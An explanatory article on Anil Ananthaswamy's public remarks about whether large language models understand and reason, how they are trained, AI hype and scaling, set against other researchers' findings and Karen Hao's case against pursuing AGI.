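# Anil Ananthaswamy's public remarks on AI understanding, hype and risks

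## Who Ananthaswamy is, where he has spoken, and how a language model works

Anil Ananthaswamy is a science journalist and author who trained as an engineer. His book *Why Machines Learn* (2024) explains the mathematics of machine learning to general readers. In machine learning, a program extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since the book appeared, he has often spoken about the field's best-known product, the large language model, which is the kind of neural network that ChatGPT runs on. A company trains the network on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then uses it to produce text. Ananthaswamy discusses whether these models understand anything, how far to believe the companies that sell them, what dangers they bring, and why people outside the industry should learn some of the mathematics.

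He earned an engineering degree at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras in 1985 and a master's at the University of Washington, then worked through the 1990s as a software engineer in Silicon Valley, according to Wikipedia's biography, *Anil Ananthaswamy*. After retraining in science communication, he joined *New Scientist* in London as an intern in 2000 and later became a staff writer and deputy news editor. He wrote three books on physics and the neuroscience of the self before turning to AI during a journalism fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019–20. He recounts in *How Did We Get Here?* that he sat in programming classes there with teenagers after almost twenty years without writing code. For his project, he asked whether a neural network could work out the motions of the planets from the observations Johannes Kepler had. He told the physicist Sean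 Carroll that he quickly found it could not. Kepler had only a few tens of planetary positions, which was far too little data, so Ananthaswamy wrote a simulation that generated years of artificial data and trained simple networks on that.

He proposed *Why Machines Learn* to his publisher in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT, and half expected his editor to turn it down because of the equations. The book covers machine learning as a whole, much of which has nothing to do with chatbots. He told Carroll that the mathematics was a fair amount for him but "pretty simple" for people who work in the field. Answering written questions from M.R. Rangaswami (2025) in *Quick Answers to Quick Questions*, he said a person needs basic linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics to understand these systems, and much more mathematics to design them. The book teaches the mathematics needed to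 understand them.

Since January 2026 he has been a Professor of Practice in data science and AI at IIT Madras, his old university. Indian universities give that title to people who made their careers outside academia. The Wikipedia biography takes the date from a post he wrote on X on 31 December 2025, and the institute's page, *Professors-of-Practice*, confirms the appointment. He was journalist-in-residence at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley until April 2025. In November 2025 Carroll also introduced him as a feature editor for *PNAS Front Matter*, the magazine section of a scientific journal. It is unclear whether he has kept that job since becoming a professor.

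### The record of his remarks

Most of what he has said about AI since the book came out is in five conversations, all from before his professorship began. The wording is more reliable in some than in others.

The Rangaswami interview, which the business site Sandhill.com published on 24 April 2025, is the safest to quote because Ananthaswamy wrote the answers himself. It has only three questions, which cover the mathematics, safety and his forecast for 2030.

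Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast of 24 November 2025 is the fullest source. It runs an hour and a quarter and has a complete, time-stamped transcript. Most of the transcript's mishearings ("8" for "ate", "retention" for "attention") are easy to correct, but a few affect the argument. At one point it has Ananthaswamy criticising language models for their "sample efficiency", which means needing few examples to learn a pattern. He plainly meant inefficiency, as he had called them extremely sample inefficient a minute earlier.

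The latest of the five is with another physicist, Brian Keating, who recorded it on a late December evening in 2025 and released it on 23 January 2026 as *The Mysterious Math Behind LLMs*. The machine transcript, titled *Anil Ananthaswamy*, is rougher than Carroll's and turns "cover art" into "COVID art", so single words in it are less reliable than whole passages. When Keating asked how Google's AI chips differ from the graphics processors that most of the industry uses, Ananthaswamy said he did not know the details.

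Earlier that month he had appeared at the Bangalore Literature Festival on a panel called "Aye, Aye, AI" with Karen Hao, the reporter who wrote *Empire of AI*, a critical book about OpenAI. The festival's programme entry for *Karen Hao* puts the panel on the first evening, and *We need 100 Earths to sustain generative AI*, an interview with Hao by Shrabonti Bagchi (2025) dated 13 December, places the festival on the previous weekend, so the panel was on 6 December. The words attributed to him on the panel come from *aye aye ai*, by maynkmodi, a blogger in the audience. The festival's own site carries almost the same text, so the two count as one source. Another audience member wrote an independent account in the NanoBits newsletter, *I met Karen Hao, author of Empire of AI*. Sentences from the panel are therefore good evidence of the gist of what he said but weaker evidence of his exact words.

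The oldest of the five, a conversation of nearly two hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, dates from 4 November 2024. The listing for *The Elegant Math Behind Machine Learning* (2024) has timed chapter headings, including one on the reliability of language models and the debate over machine understanding, and one on ethics and society. These headings show only which subjects came up. He gave other interviews around the same time, including one to Sarah Webb (2024), in *Anil Ananthaswamy*, about that year's Nobel prizes for AI work, and one to the New Books Network (2025) about the book.

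No remarks by Ananthaswamy on AI from later in 2026 had been found by early December. His last recorded opinions are therefore almost a year old, and because AI changes quickly, each needs a date.

Some of the ideas Ananthaswamy discusses in interviews came from other people. Keating proposed that the success of language models might lock the world into an inferior technology, as happened with the QWERTY keyboard. Ananthaswamy agreed, and added that he "hadn't thought of it" in that way. In the same interview he repeated a phrase about AI models choking "on their own exhaust" when they train on text that other models wrote, and said he had forgotten whose it was.

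His journalism calls for even more caution, because a news feature reports what researchers found and what their colleagues think of it, usually without the reporter's own verdict. Quanta Magazine's list of his articles, *Anil Ananthaswamy*, includes "New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text", from January 2024, and "Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations", from January 2025. The two articles cover different lines of research by different people, and magazine editors commonly write the headlines, so the contrast between them is not evidence that he changed his mind. The articles show which arguments he knows well, but evidence of his own views has to come from places where he speaks for himself.

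### "The dog ate my homework"

Almost everything he says about the limits of language models is based on how they work, which he explains with a standard example. To follow it, readers need to know what an artificial neuron is.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, designed the first artificial neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Each of its neurons is a small calculation. It multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and compares the total with a threshold. With three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃:

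output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b > 0, and −1 otherwise.

The weights and the bias are the neuron's parameters, and training means adjusting them. Mathematicians soon proved that if a straight line (or, with more inputs, a flat surface) can separate two classes of examples, Rosenblatt's procedure will find one in a finite number of steps. Ananthaswamy says this proof made him want to write the book. The proof covers only a single layer of neurons. Modern networks stack many layers, each feeding the next, and he told Carroll that nobody can guarantee that training such a network will reach the best possible parameter settings. In practice, training finds good ones.

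The example, "The dog ate my homework", shows why a good predictor has to use the whole context. A program has to supply the missing last word. If it looks only at "my", it could choose almost anything. Given "ate my", it would probably choose "lunch" or "dinner". "Homework" becomes likely only when the program also takes "dog" into account, because people have written the schoolchild's excuse so many times.

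A language model first turns each of the four visible words into a vector, a list of numbers that gives a point in a space of, say, a thousand dimensions. Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be words or parts of words. The vectors then pass through the layers of a transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. At each layer, an operation called attention adjusts every vector using the others. Ananthaswamy describes this to Carroll as "very neat matrix math" and leaves out the details, so the standard version follows.

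The layer multiplies each word's vector by three matrices of parameters to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update "my", it takes the dot product of the query for "my" with each word's key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It then converts these scores into positive shares that add up to one. Suppose the shares are 0.1 for "The", 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "ate" and 0.1 for "my". The layer mixes the four value vectors in those proportions and adds the mixture to the old vector for "my", which now contains a good deal of information about the dog. Further layers repeat the operation with different matrices. In models that generate text, each word's vector draws only on that word and the words before it. The model therefore uses the last vector to predict the next word, since it is the only one that has drawn on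 all four words.

The model uses that last vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Next-token prediction always outputs just this list of probabilities, and the program then picks a token from it.

At the start of training, the parameters are random, so the prediction is effectively random too. The right answer is known because the word was there before someone covered it. The ideal output would give "homework" a probability of one and every other word a probability of zero. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. With a vocabulary of a thousand words, an untrained model gives "homework" a probability of about one in a thousand, for an error of 6.9. If training raises that probability to one half, the error falls to 0.7.

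The error depends on every parameter in the network, and calculus yields, for each of them, the direction in which a small change would reduce it. The method for working this out is backpropagation. It starts from the error at the output and goes back through the layers one at a time, using the chain rule. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how to train networks of several layers this way. One obstacle had been the perceptron's abrupt jump from −1 to 1, which has no usable slope; researchers replaced it with a smooth curve. Every parameter then moves a small step:

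new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight).

After the step, the same four words yield a slightly higher probability for "homework". The developers repeat this for a large part of the text on the internet, working in batches so that an improvement on one sentence does not ruin the others. Ananthaswamy says this takes months. He estimates that current models have close to a trillion parameters, though he acknowledges that the companies do not publish the number. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, as people must when they train a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, because the correct answer is the next word in the text.

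The example simplifies in two ways. In practice, a model predicts the next token at every position in a single pass ("dog" after "The", "ate" after "The dog"), and all of these predictions count towards the error. The example also omits the later stages of training, which matters more for judging his views. Next-token prediction on collected text is only the first stage in making a chatbot. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on mathematics and programming problems whose results a computer can check. These later stages adjust the same parameters and leave the form of the output unchanged, but they reward something other than resemblance to internet text.

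None of this training happens when someone asks the finished chatbot a question. The question goes through the layers once, from input to output, in what engineers call the forward pass. The program picks a token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the forward pass again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same question can produce different answers. Ananthaswamy told Carroll's listeners that a person using ChatGPT is "just using the feedforward part", and he told Keating that developers train a model and then freeze it. The weights stay the same throughout a conversation, and only the input text changes.

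## Whether language models reason and understand

Ananthaswamy rarely gives a yes-or-no answer about whether language models understand. He discusses narrower abilities: giving correct answers, learning from few examples, applying an abstraction from one field to another, continuing to learn after training, and having experiences. A system can have one of these without the others, just as a pocket calculator gives correct answers without learning anything.

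He is also careful with everyday words such as "think" and "reason". In October 2025 he spoke at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences (ICTS) in Bengaluru about reasoning models, which produce long intermediate text before they answer. The abstract published by ICTS (2025) describes these models as "ostensibly" thinking and reasoning by using extra computing power to explore several routes to an answer.

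### No guarantee of a right answer

His argument about correctness, which he gave to Carroll in November 2025 and to Keating a month later, has four steps:

1. On every forward pass, a language model produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The program samples from those probabilities, so chance enters into the answer.
3. Even if the program always took the likeliest token, no theorem shows that this token would be the right one.
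4. Nobody can therefore be 100% sure that an answer is accurate, however large the model.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, because a program can pick the most likely token every time and still be wrong. Ananthaswamy acknowledged to Carroll that models were getting much better at being correct, but called this "an asymptotic thing", meaning that they approach perfect accuracy but never reach it. He told Keating that anyone who looks at the mathematics can see why models hallucinate. He finds the word "hallucination" problematic because the same procedure generates both right and wrong answers.

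The conclusion is true, but people have no such guarantee either. Mathematicians publish faulty proofs and witnesses misremember. Ananthaswamy made the same comparison when he told Keating that the brain's predictions also involve chance and sometimes go wrong. He had told Carroll that the missing guarantee was one reason why larger language models alone would not reach general intelligence. The lack of a guarantee cannot support that claim by itself, because human intelligence has no guarantee either. The important questions are how often errors happen and whether anyone catches them.

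Some made-up numbers, which are neither measurements nor Ananthaswamy's, show how much this depends on the set-up. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.999, an answer runs to 1,000 tokens, the errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the answer. The chance that the whole answer is right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Now suppose that a model solves a hard problem only 5% of the time, but makes 100 independent attempts, and a perfect checker examines each one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

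1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

Neither case is quite realistic. Many odd tokens do no harm, and a model often corrects a slip a few lines later, so long answers can do far better than 37%. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail in the same ways, so a hundred of them help less than a hundred independent ones. Still, the second case is close to what happens with formal proofs. The proof-checking language Lean accepts only valid steps, so a reader can rely on a proof that passes even though the model that wrote it isn't guaranteed to be right. Most questions about history or medicine have no comparable checker.

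A model can also decline to answer. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), agree with Ananthaswamy about the first stage of training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they calculate, a model fresh from next-token training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. But they hold that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can say that it does not know. Models guess, on their account, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. They propose taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs three points, a model that is right with probability p can expect

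p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, so it should answer only when p is above 0.75. OpenAI's own figures show how much abstaining can change. On a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The two gave nearly the same share of right answers.

Ananthaswamy was right to tell Keating that models "will always output something", but that output can be "I don't know". Activity inside the network can also differ between true and false answers, even if the same procedure produces both. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. The model declines to answer by default, but internal signals for a familiar name switch that default off.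 Some false answers arose when the name was familiar but the model had no facts about the person. Developers can look for errors of this kind, so hallucination is less uniform than the phrase "exactly the same procedure" suggests.

### Kepler's planets

Ananthaswamy's complaint that neural networks need too many examples goes back to his Kepler project at MIT. In *The Elegant Math of Machine Learning*, he recounts that he needed a decade of simulated daily positions, about 3,650 for each planet, compared with Kepler's few tens. After many false starts, his network could predict where Mars might be in five years. He calls this "Kepler's ghost in the machine", and adds that Kepler did much more with much less. Kepler found laws, for instance that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, while the network only predicted positions from other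 positions.

The comparison between the two learners is lopsided, as Ananthaswamy told Carroll, because his network started from random weights while Kepler already knew a great deal of geometry. (He also credited Kepler with calculus, which came later.) He thought a language model might have comparable prior knowledge from human text, and that it would be interesting to see one try the problem. Tom Brown and colleagues showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that a trained language model can pick up some new patterns from a handful of examples in its input.

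But models gain that ability only after an enormous amount of training. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, at least 100,000 times as much. Ananthaswamy's point about sample efficiency therefore holds for a model learning from scratch, but it is much weaker for one that has already been trained.

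The missing law is a separate matter from the amount of data. Ananthaswamy told Carroll that his network's weights probably embodied something very similar to what Kepler had worked out, and that the difficulty was how to extract it in symbols. Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues tested an idea close to this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in a vast number of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the orbits with great accuracy. They then trained it a little further, on a small amount of data, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the model had picked up Newton's law from the orbits, this should have been easy. The law is

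F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To find out what law the model's force predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the numbers. It returned a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when given the true state of each system. General-purpose reasoning models of the time also failed to recover the law when given example forces in their input.

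The result does not quite contradict Ananthaswamy, who guessed that the network contained something like Kepler's description of orbits. Vafa's model may well have contained that, but it lacked the deeper law that explains the orbits and also applies to a falling apple. So the problem may be worse than the difficulty of extracting a general law from a network, since a network can predict orbits very well without containing one.

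With more help, a network can recover Newton's law of gravity. In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos, Niall Jeffrey and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, then ran symbolic regression on it. This produced the law and estimates of the bodies' masses. But the researchers had built in two of Newton's laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, makes a similar complaint in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* about BACON, a decades-old program whose admirers said it had rediscovered Kepler's laws, when it had been given data that already fitted them. Collins thinks that deciding which observations count as data is the larger part of the job.

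### Abstraction, continual learning and world models

Ananthaswamy told Keating that people learn an abstraction from one problem and use it to solve a problem in a completely different domain, and that language models "can't generalize the way we do". There was good evidence for this at the time. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a test by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. Every model in the test did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems.

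Ananthaswamy also described theoretical limits on language models in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). He reported that they struggle with compositional tasks, which require combining the answers to several smaller problems. His opening example is a 1962 logic puzzle in which the solver must work out who owns a zebra from fifteen sentences about five houses. Mind Matters' *Programmers admit fundamental limits to chatbot thinking* highlighted the article's bluntest passage, which describes language models as "fundamentally matching the patterns they've seen" and step-by-step prompting as more sophisticated pattern matching. The mathematical results imply that for any given model, some compositional task is too complex. Models may still be able to solve very hard problems, and the limit does not sharply distinguish them from people, who also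 run out of working memory and use paper.

It has since become harder to say what would count as carrying an abstraction into a new domain. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz reminds the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of a program they had discussed five years earlier, which played an Atari game brilliantly but had to relearn it when someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. Mitchell replies that language models are different because their training covers nearly everything, so "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything". She does not conclude that they reason as people do, and she wants controlled experiments. To show why, she describes an AI system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. Researchers removed the diagrams and found that it could still do the task,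 because the wording of the questions gave the answers away.

On continual learning, Ananthaswamy says that a language model with frozen weights retains only a snapshot of what it ingested. If developers train it on something new, he says, it may lose part of what it had learned before, whereas people mostly keep what they know as they learn more. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* quotes OpenAI's own GPT-4 report, according to which the model "does not learn from experience" once in use. Developers can work around this by having a model write notes to consult later, but those notes are extra input that it must reread each time.

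In December 2025, Ananthaswamy was most intrigued by research on world models, which are internal models of an environment that a system can use to predict what will happen. Quanta Magazine credits the psychologist Kenneth Craik with the idea that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives there before acting. Ananthaswamy thinks world models could also help with sample efficiency, since a system that runs its own simulations produces some of the experience it learns from. Two months earlier, he had written for Quanta about V-JEPA, a Meta system that learns from ordinary video.

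Researchers disagree about whether language models already have world models. The models can say in what order to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and grass, a question they have presumably never seen. Vafa gives that example in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, but he doubts that such success reflects deep understanding. He and his colleagues trained a model on directions around Manhattan, and its routes were accurate 99% of the time. Yet when they reconstructed the map implied by its answers, they found nonexistent roads, including some that jumped across Central Park. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues had reported something more coherent. They trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the network's choice of moves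 changed to suit the altered board. Training on sequences can therefore produce a usable world model, but accurate output alone does not show that a network has one.

### Relativity without Einstein

Carroll had watched a language model take gravitational-wave data and a page of instructions and produce a whole paper, with code and figures, within an hour. He thought a new conceptualisation like Kepler's would be much harder. Ananthaswamy agreed and passed on a thought experiment he had recently heard: if a language model were trained on physics up to 1915, with nothing about relativity, could it come up with Einstein's theory? He first called this "very unlikely", then corrected himself to "impossible at this point".

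He reasons that a language model learns the patterns in its training data, that relativity was not among the patterns in the physics of the time, and that language models cannot answer questions about patterns absent from their data. He hedged this last claim at the end of the interview, saying "you never say no with these things".

Later results count against that premise. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed on 23 November, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI, and Aaronson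 discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The proofs show that for large tables the permanent, unlike the determinant, cannot be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. All of these proofs have versions in Lean.

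None of them was in the training text, so models can produce important results that nobody had written down. One could still call this recombination. Mitchell, discussing an earlier AI solution to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, wondered how many wrong paths the model had tried before it connected two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way. She still considers making such a connection creative. Einstein also built on existing work, including a geometry of curved spaces from the 1850s.

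New mathematics also differs from a new physical theory in other ways. People had stated these conjectures precisely decades earlier, and a program can check a proof. In 1911 nobody had written down "find the equations of curved spacetime" as an open problem, and Einstein had to decide which accepted ideas to give up. Checking the mathematics in Lean would not have settled the matter either, because the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a mathematically sound rival theory of gravity in 1913. His theory fails because it predicts that gravity does not bend starlight, and astronomers needed an eclipse to see that it does. Collins makes a similar distinction. He accepts that computers can discover things in a "closed space", such as a game or a fixed body of clean data, but he thinks that science also requires membership of a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems.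 Einstein is an awkward case for Collins because he collected no data and did some of his best work as a patent clerk, although he did read other physicists' work and write to them.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed running the thought experiment as a test. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. The earlier date makes the test better because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had published a draft of the theory, with the wrong equations for gravity, by 1913. A model trained on all the physics up to 1915 would have to correct that draft rather than invent a theory. Even with the 1911 cutoff, the training data would include special relativity and Einstein's insight that a person in free fall feels no gravity.

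The obstacle is a shortage of old text. In December 2025 a group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth described Ranke-4B, a family of language models built for humanities research and trained only on historical documents. The training text for one of the models ends in 1913. The models have 4 billion parameters and learned from 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Meta used for Llama 3. If a model of that size failed to find relativity, the reason might be only the sample inefficiency that Ananthaswamy complains of. A success would be hard to interpret if a misdated book or a leading question might have supplied the answer.

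### Intelligence without experience

Keating asked whether a machine could find new laws of physics without feeling the tingle down the spine that Einstein felt at his happiest thought. Ananthaswamy doubted that the tingle was necessary. He called intelligence and consciousness "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other, and said that a system might come up with something new without feeling joy or pain.

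Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, draws a similar distinction between phenomenal consciousness, the first-person feel of being someone, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. He argues that thinking and understanding need at most access consciousness, which current models can have. The philosopher Cheryl Chen disagrees in the Harvard Gazette piece. She argues that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not, whereas someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain. Ananthaswamy has not fully adopted either position, but because he treats understanding and consciousness as independent, he has no reason to deny that a model understands merely because it feels nothing.

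He told Keating that machines could in principle have experiences if three things are true: that everything about human intelligence and consciousness comes down to the workings of matter, that computation captures all of it, and that the computation does not depend on what carries it out, so silicon would work as well as cells. He called this "a big if" and said the question was open. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whose 2026 TED talk Kossowska (2026) describes in *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk*, considers conscious AI very unlikely. Seth accepts that consciousness has a material basis but objects to the second and third conditions, because he doubts that computation is enough and suspects that being alive matters.

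Ananthaswamy's one forecast in this area concerns self-modelling machines. In his earlier book *The Man Who Wasn't There* he wrote about people whose sense of self has gone wrong. In his explanation of such conditions, the brain predicts its own state as well as the outside world, and a false prediction still feels real. He told Keating that engineers are "not too far away" from simple machines that model themselves in this way, and that a machine with false predictions about its own state would be "hallucinating about itself". Such a machine would not have to be conscious to report its own condition wrongly and act on the report.

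## Hype, scaling and the distance to general intelligence

When Rangaswami asked in April 2025 what AI would do for business leaders and consumers by 2030, Ananthaswamy replied that seeing even two years ahead would take "a very clear crystal ball". He was sure that machine learning was here to stay, and said that image recognition, considered extremely hard a decade earlier, had become a mature technology. He called large language models "the wild card". Big companies, he said, were betting that scaling them up would bring superhuman abilities, close to what many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). He agreed that scaling had produced amazing results, but reported concerns that models built on the transformer and next-token prediction might be limited in principle.

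The bet rests on a regularity that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A model's average prediction error, L, falls smoothly as developers spend more computing power, C, on training it well:

L ∝ C^(−0.05), approximately.

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. The formula does not predict which abilities will appear as the error falls, and the companies are betting on those abilities.

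By November 2025 Ananthaswamy had a firmer opinion. When Carroll asked him whether progress would come from more scaling or from a conceptual leap, he first asked "scaling what?" He said scaling had worked so far because training on text needs almost no human labour. He doubted that more of it would produce general intelligence, since language models don't guarantee right answers and need too many examples. He said most people in the field expected another advance like the 2017 transformer paper. He thought AI that could handle patterns absent from its training data was "one or two steps" of that size away, and ended with a hunch that "two or three breakthroughs" remained before "something quite transformative". He gave no date for this and did not call it AGI.

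Others were saying much the same. Yann LeCun, then about to leave Meta, said that scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI, as the news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In an interview released the day after Carroll's, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

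Ananthaswamy sounded gloomier on a panel with Karen Hao twelve days after Carroll released the podcast. According to the Bangalore Literature Festival's account, he responded to the moderator's question about the hype by contrasting today's narrow systems with people, who transfer abstractions between domains. He concluded, "We are nowhere close to that." Only that conclusion is quoted directly. The rest is the reporter's summary, which describes current AI as able to do just one thing. That description fits a face-recognition program much better than a chatbot that translates, writes code and explains tax forms.

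Ananthaswamy's "two or three breakthroughs" on the podcast and "nowhere close" on the panel can both be true, because breakthroughs can take very different amounts of time. Thirty-one years passed between the 1986 backpropagation paper and the transformer. General intelligence is a long way off if the next advances come that slowly, but not if a well-funded field finds them in three years. Ananthaswamy has not said how long he thinks a breakthrough takes. Still, he was talking about nearly the same ability on both occasions, and someone who heard only the podcast would have expected it much sooner than someone who heard only the panel.

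### Hao's case against building AGI

Hao told the same audience that people typically define AGI as a theoretical system with "parity with human capabilities" across a wide variety of tasks. But nobody has a good way to measure human capabilities, she said, so companies can define the term to suit themselves. She gave four definitions from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, describes AGI to consumers as a magical digital assistant. The company presents it to the US government as something that will cure cancer and solve climate change. Its deal with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that earns $100 billion, and its website defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. She concluded that in the corporate world AGI "has largely been a marketing term".

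Her examples show that OpenAI uses the word loosely, but not that the word is meaningless. The website's definition is vague about borderline cases, yet one could imagine evidence that a system does or doesn't meet it. Ananthaswamy's own use shifts too. He associated the word with superhuman ability in April and with the transfer of abstractions in December, and a system might well have the first without the second.

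Hao also said that AI began as a scientific discipline driven by curiosity, and that money and ideology came later. Ananthaswamy gave a similar history on the panel, tracing the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester for a meeting about machines that would use language and reason. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) doubts that there was ever such an innocent period, arguing that the term was marketing from its first use because McCarthy needed a label that would appeal to funders and distinguish the project from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Both accounts may be right, since researchers driven by curiosity still need funding.

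Hao recommends that companies stop pursuing AGI and build narrow systems instead. Her case is partly about power and partly about engineering. On engineering, she argues that if a company tells the public its machine can do anything, people will use it in ways its designers never planned for, and the company cannot make it safe because it cannot foresee all the abuses. The developer of a narrow system can test for a well-defined set of uses and fix the likely problems before release.

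Ananthaswamy replied that he saw "an essential conflict" between what companies may be doing and human curiosity. Critics of AI often complain that machines lack curiosity, which people value in one another. If we value it, he argued, we won't be able to stop researchers from being curious about thinking machines. He added that this research goes back to the 1940s and 1950s and is happening in laboratories everywhere, not only in companies.

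This is a fair point about research, but it does little to answer Hao's argument. People can study how minds work without enormous data centres or a product for a billion users, and a government that cannot stop their curiosity can still regulate what they build and sell. Her own proposal has other weaknesses. Narrow systems can do harm while working as designed, as when a state uses face recognition to track dissidents. General systems also do things that nobody would have commissioned a narrow system to do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a single model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped engineers with software migrations that were otherwise infeasible.

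Anthropic's release also offers a compromise of sorts by limiting what most users can do with a general system. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Hao could answer that such safeguards cover only the dangers the company has thought of.

### Lock-in, data and energy

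A technology can stay dominant after something better has appeared. The economist W. Brian Arthur described how this lock-in works in 1989. In a simple model, a technology is worth q + rn to its next user, where q is its quality, n is the number of existing users, and r is the value each of them adds by making parts, skills and support easier to find. If r = 1, a new technology of quality 15 is worth less to the next user than an established one of quality 10 once the established one has more than five extra users. Each further user then chooses the established technology, which widens the gap.

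Keating raised the worry that the success of language models would crowd out AI better suited to finding new laws of physics. Ananthaswamy agreed that the field was "certainly locked into this particular form of AI" for the moment. He attributed this mainly to the mass of text on the internet and the money flowing to people who believe in scaling. He supposed that many smart researchers might otherwise be working on models that generalise better, learn from fewer examples or use less energy, and that such work had "probably" lost funding, but he gave no figures. The article in Transformer describes researchers with billions of dollars to spend on alternatives, and Sutskever's new company alone has raised $3 billion. So the boom may have reduced the alternatives' share of funding while increasing the total they receive. Ananthaswamy also doubted that graphics chips were locking the field in,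 because almost any rival method would need the same matrix arithmetic.

Keating also worried that the internet is finite, and suggested that if every company trains on the same text, their models will converge and improve only slowly. Ananthaswamy thought this "entirely possible", since developers had already scraped what was freely available. But companies and institutions hold a lot of structured data behind their firewalls, which he considered much better than web text. Copyright and privacy may keep it out of public models. Models can also generate training data, but errors may build up from one generation to the next.

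That danger is smallest where a program can check the results, as in mathematics, because developers can discard the wrong solutions and train on the rest. According to Lyall's *Demis Hassabis*, an article on the head of Google DeepMind, synthetic data did fill gaps where real data looked scarce, and the scaling laws held for longer than many people had expected. Ananthaswamy preferred a different way to ease the data shortage. He expected somebody to invent algorithms that learn continually and from fewer examples.

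When Keating asked about rivals to the current approach, Ananthaswamy first talked about energy use. An ordinary artificial neuron always has some output value, so if engineers built one directly in hardware, it would constantly hold an output voltage and draw power. A biological neuron collects its inputs and only occasionally fires a short train of voltage spikes. He said that networks of spiking neurons running on neuromorphic chips might use a hundredth of the energy or less, and that engineers could still build a language model from them.

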